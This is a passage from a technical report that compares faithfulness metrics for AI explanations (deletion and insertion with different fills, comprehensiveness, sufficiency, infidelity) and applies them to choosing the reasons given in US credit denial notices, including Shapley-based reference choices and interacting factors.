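|---|---|---|
| AHA, unrefined | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX, which also removes patches | 0.486 | 0.463 |

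Under ROAD, the two methods that optimise deletion and insertion lost 0.161 and 0.126, while the others lost about 0.02 each. MDA fell behind TIS, and AHA's lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. ROAD may differ from the other test in more than its fill, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But that wouldn't explain why only the optimised methods lost so much, so part of their advantage evidently came from fitting the other test.

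If a ranking optimised with one fill also scored well with another, that would show it doesn't depend on peculiarities of the first fill, such as the hard edges of black patches. The evidence is stronger the more the fills differ. On a linear model, for example, noise and a constant fill with the same mean give the same average output, so training with the noise and testing with the constant would hardly be a new test.

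Failure under a new fill would not show that the explanation is wrong, because changing the fill changes the question. In the linear example with three features, training on a zero baseline would produce the order that is exactly right for that baseline but scores worse than another order under a baseline of 0.5.

Changing the fill also can't reveal an explainer that has learned what usually matters instead of what matters to this classifier. A map that outlines the main object would score well under any fill as long as the classifier relies on the object. Detecting the problem requires a classifier known to rely on an unusual feature. Schinagl and colleagues built one by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses, after which the classifier correctly labelled all sunglasses photographs containing the circle. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier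 at first highlighted the ordinary features of sunglasses, and its maps shifted to the circle only over several refinement steps using the altered classifier. Schinagl and colleagues present this as a success for refinement, but the first map described the classifier AHA was trained on, not the one making the prediction.

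## Choosing a metric for credit denial notices

Which faithfulness score matters depends on what the explanation is for. US law partly answers that question for lenders by requiring them to explain credit denials and giving some guidance on what the explanations must contain. Shanklin and colleagues use credit denial notices to examine how far a concrete purpose can settle the choice between metrics that disagree.

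### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two of the metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare, along with a benchmark of seven text datasets. Both metrics grade a rationale, the set of words that an explanation selects as the basis for a prediction. If p is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

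sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. If a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive, but 40% without the rationale and 90% with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Comprehensiveness corresponds to one point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to one point on an insertion curve.

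To grade methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and average the results. On film reviews, they found:

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

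The gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The same reversal occurs on five of the seven datasets, although the sufficiency gaps there are only 0.009 to 0.015. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they don't favor either metric.

### One model and three rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each contradict the other two. Their example has four features, all equal to 1, and removal sets a feature to 0. The model's outputs are:

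| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but feature 1 | 8 |
| All but feature 2 | 17 |
| All but feature 3 | 18 |
| All but feature 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The infidelity test removes one feature at a time, so the best attribution is the four resulting drops in output, (12, 3, 2, 1). Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two highest-scoring features as the rationale. For the attribution (2, 1, 4, 3), the rationale is features 3 and 4. Removing them lowers the output from 20 to 1, so comprehensiveness is 19. Keeping only them lowers it to 6, so sufficiency is 14.

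| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The proof works because the metrics use the model's outputs on different inputs. Infidelity depends on the outputs with three features present, and the other two metrics depend on the outputs with two, so choosing one set of outputs does not determine the other. The model is reasonable in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

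All three metrics remove features by setting them to zero, so their disagreement comes from which features they remove together, not from the fill value. On an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not conflict in this way, because the drop in the model's output from removing the rationale and the drop from removing everything else would always add up to the same total.

### Three parts of a metric

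Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by the comparisons it makes, the response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input minus a random perturbation | The output changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
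| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of features replaced with a baseline | The output falls more for sets with higher total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | The output falls | Single comparison |
| AOPC | Growing numbers of top-ranked regions replaced with random values | The output falls | Mean |
| PGI | Noise added to the top features | The output moves in either direction | Mean |
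| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The output stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | The output is high | Mean |
| PGU | Noise added to all but the top features | The output barely moves | Mean |

The removal choice belongs to the column of altered inputs and covers both which features change together and what replaces them. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, give higher scores to the same model response and differ only in the inputs they test. Replacing pixels with a blur instead of black in a deletion test also changes only this column.

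The framework requires a metric to choose its altered inputs without querying the model, and to measure the model's response using only its outputs on the original and altered inputs. ROAR falls outside the framework because it trains new models.

### Different questions or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why metrics might disagree:

- Researchers may have rival ideas of faithfulness. One might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and another might require only that removing the explanation lower the output.
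- They may share one idea of faithfulness but fill in the details that it leaves open in different ways.
- They may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors, such as two approximations of the same distribution of replacement values.

One argument is that most of the disagreement between the eight metrics comes from details left open. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores alone doesn't specify one. Highlighting "great" in a review could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word alone is enough to produce it. A faithful explanation must make a true claim, but what it claims depends on how it is used.

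On this view, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities, each defined exactly by its own formula, so collecting more data would not make them agree. The choice between them should depend on which quantity fits the intended use.

The argument is persuasive for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the framework partly assumes its conclusion. The eight metrics share a standard of accuracy because the framework's conditions admit only metrics that compare outputs. Researchers who want an explanation to describe the model's internal computation would reject that standard, so the analysis can't show that rival ideas of faithfulness are unimportant.

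A precisely defined formula can still poorly measure what its user wants to know, as when black patches push a classifier towards unrelated classes. Ordinary measurement error may also contribute to the low reliability that Tomsett and colleagues found.

Shanklin and colleagues accept that the value used to replace a feature could either define the question or be a way of answering it, depending on the setting. Comparing a rejected applicant with the average customer answers a different question from comparing them with someone who barely qualified. Covering part of an image with a black or grey patch is usually a way of testing what the network would do without that evidence, and either colour can fail as a test.

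### What the law requires

Congress added the notice requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that denies credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The requirement also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that the requirement applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew the warning in 2025, but the requirement itself remains in force.

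The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation doesn't require a particular method of choosing reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

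Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the requirement. Lenders who have to explain themselves should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should be able to correct errors or improve their chances next time.

### Wells Fargo's procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose the reasons for a credit denial. The researchers worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. It compares the rejected applicant, D, with an approved reference applicant, A, and divides the difference between their predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds) among the factors.

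The method, baseline Shapley, is a version of SHAP in which the factors not yet added take A's values instead of averages from the data. With two factors, the first one contributes

½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

which is its effect with the other factor at D's value, averaged with its effect at A's value.

They tested the method on simulated credit card data with a neural network that rejects applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of every predictor and a default probability of 1.6%. The contributions for two rejected applicants were:

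| Group of factors | Applicant with 29.4% default probability | Applicant with 85.8% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | **1.925** | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Accounts past due | 0 | **4.476** |
| Balance | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilization (share of available credit in use) | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Without grouping, the two largest contributions for the riskier applicant are the number of accounts 30 days past due (1.850) and the total amount past due (1.712), ahead of credit history (1.565). A notice with two reasons would describe the same problem twice. Grouping combines the two past-due factors and makes credit history the second reason.

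Shanklin and colleagues translate the procedure into their three-part form. The equivalent metric draws a random group of the applicant's factors, using the Shapley weights that also appear in infidelity's regression, and replaces their values with the reference applicant's. It measures the fall in predicted risk and the fraction of the notice's factors that are in the group. The notice's score is the correlation between these two numbers across groups. Among notices that name the same number of factors, this score gives the same ranking as the average Shapley contribution of the named factors.

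The bank's notice therefore always gets the best score on this metric, but the translation is useful because it shows which choices need justification. Shanklin and colleagues examine the reference applicant and the treatment of interacting factors, and leave the correlation for later work.

### The choice of reference applicant

Nair and colleagues let the lender choose any approved reference. They discuss percentile profiles, the closest point on the approval boundary, and the closest point that changes only factors the applicant can improve.

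Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to that boundary suits this setting. A denial notice explains why the lender rejected someone instead of approving them, so it should compare the applicant with the standard for approval. One of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score for comparison. This also shows applicants where they fell short, which serves the educational purpose.

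In Wells Fargo's example, the applicant with a default probability of 29.4% is 0.22 above the rejection threshold in log-odds and 3.24 above the reference applicant. The procedure divides up the full 3.24, but about 93% of it lies between the reference and the threshold, where the bank would have approved everyone.

The case for a nearby reference is good but not conclusive, because the regulation's other example uses the average of all applicants. A nearby reference also doesn't determine the reason. The rejected applicant from the start of this report has an income of $40,000, a debt of $20,000 and one year in her job. Her score of 3 is below the passing score of 5. The table compares her with two applicants who passed with exactly 5 points:

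| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Time in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: $40,000 income, $10,000 debt, new to the job | 0 | −3 | +1 | Debt |
| Ben: $40,000 income, $20,000 debt, three years in the job | 0 | 0 | −2 | Time in job |

Both reasons are accurate, since she would have passed with $10,000 less debt or with two more years in her job. Averaging over many references doesn't remove the problem, because the same formula can still give the same applicant a different reason depending on who else applied. If half of the applicants at the passing score resemble Ana and half resemble Ben, the average contributions are −1.5 for debt and −0.5 for time in the job, so the notice lists debt. If four in five resemble Ben, the averages are −0.6 and −1.4, so the notice lists time in the job.

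Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo proposal, and Burakov found this effect in a simulation of credit bureau records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They compared each rejected applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. One rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. Delinquency was the main reason for the rejection when the comparison group was a random sample of narrowly approved applicants. The main reason changed to revolving credit, which covers card balances and limits, when the group had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley method doesn't determine which group to use.

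Some removal rules are less suitable for denial notices. A lender could use conditional removal, which averages over people who match the applicant on everything else. Sudjianto and Burakov use this method to measure how much a factor reveals about default. If people with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and an applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. They don't consider this a reason for denial, because it measures information about risk and doesn't compare the applicant with anyone who was approved. For example, if a record lists the same delinquency twice, neither entry adds information once the other is known, even though the delinquency may be why the lender denied the application.

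### Factors that matter only together

The other open question is what to do when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. However, correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

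The choice between notices depends on what the lender wants to measure:

| Reasons named | Average Shapley contribution | Fall from correcting each alone, added up | Fall from correcting both | Risk from these two factors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Credit history and utilization | 2 | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency and credit history | 2.5 | 7 | **7** | 3 |

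Comprehensiveness is the fall in log-odds when both factors are corrected. The last column gives the same ranking as sufficiency. Delinquency and utilization would score the same as the pair in the last row, because the two interacting factors are interchangeable. An applicant who can fix two problems should fix delinquency and one of the interacting factors, but a notice explaining where most of the risk came from would name delinquency and inquiries.

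Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend replacing the Shapley value with the effects of single corrections, because those fail in the opposite case, where a model penalises an applicant if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero. They conclude that the bank would have to explain why shares of a joint effect should determine which reasons appear in the notice, and how that helps applicants. The rule that lenders needn't explain how a factor counted against someone doesn't justify the choice, because it doesn't specify how to rank the factors.

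### A convenient reference

A framework that accepts several answers lets a lender choose the one it prefers. This is easy with the baseline Shapley value, because a factor contributes nothing if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. Suppose a lender's model illegally penalises women. If the lender compares rejected women only with approved women, sex will never appear as a reason. The notice would pass the lender's own metric but defeat the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination. Matching on similar records has a milder version of this effect. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, it displaced delinquency as the main reason.

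Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier warnings that providers can use the ambiguity of explanations to pick ones that are hard to contest. They propose reporting each choice and its justification. The report would reveal the comparison between women, but applicants would not see it because they receive only the reasons for denial. The paper's formal conditions also require the reference to be fixed independently of the explanation. This stops a lender from adjusting the reference to suit a particular notice, but not from adopting a convenient rule for everyone. An auditor could also recalculate the notices with several defensible references and check how often the main reason changes.

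Excluding retraining tests matters less here, because a notice has to describe the model that rejected the applicant. The exclusion does limit the broader claim about faithfulness, because the framework gives no way to tell whether ROAR's disagreements with other metrics come from measuring different things or from errors.

### What readers take an explanation to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". To complete it, they argue that people who see an explanation attribute intentions to the model, and that the explanation should be true as people will understand it.

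Their main example is a selector and predictor pair like those that EVAL-X tests, applied to text. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else, but the selector can encode the label in which words it picks. For one such system, a classifier given only the positions of the selected words predicted the system's decisions on film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanation is faithful by the usual definition but still misleads anyone who thinks the predictor relied on the words' meaning.

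Readers might take highlighted words as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that guarantees the second reading is correct. It predicts from the whole text, selects some words, and checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. This check is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency, so choosing their reading also means choosing sufficiency as the metric.

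Their approach to credit denials would start with how applicants read a notice. Many would probably take "too much debt" to mean that they would have got the loan with less debt. That reading supports using a reference near the passing score and counts against splitting joint effects, but neither paper tests how applicants interpret these notices. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the legal rules and their purposes, and don't treat the reader's interpretation as decisive.

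Jacovi and Goldberg's system guarantees that the selected words support the decision, but not that they include all the evidence. A notice built the same way could name any set of factors sufficient for rejection and leave out a larger one. The official interpretation of Regulation B forbids this if the omitted factor was a principal reason.
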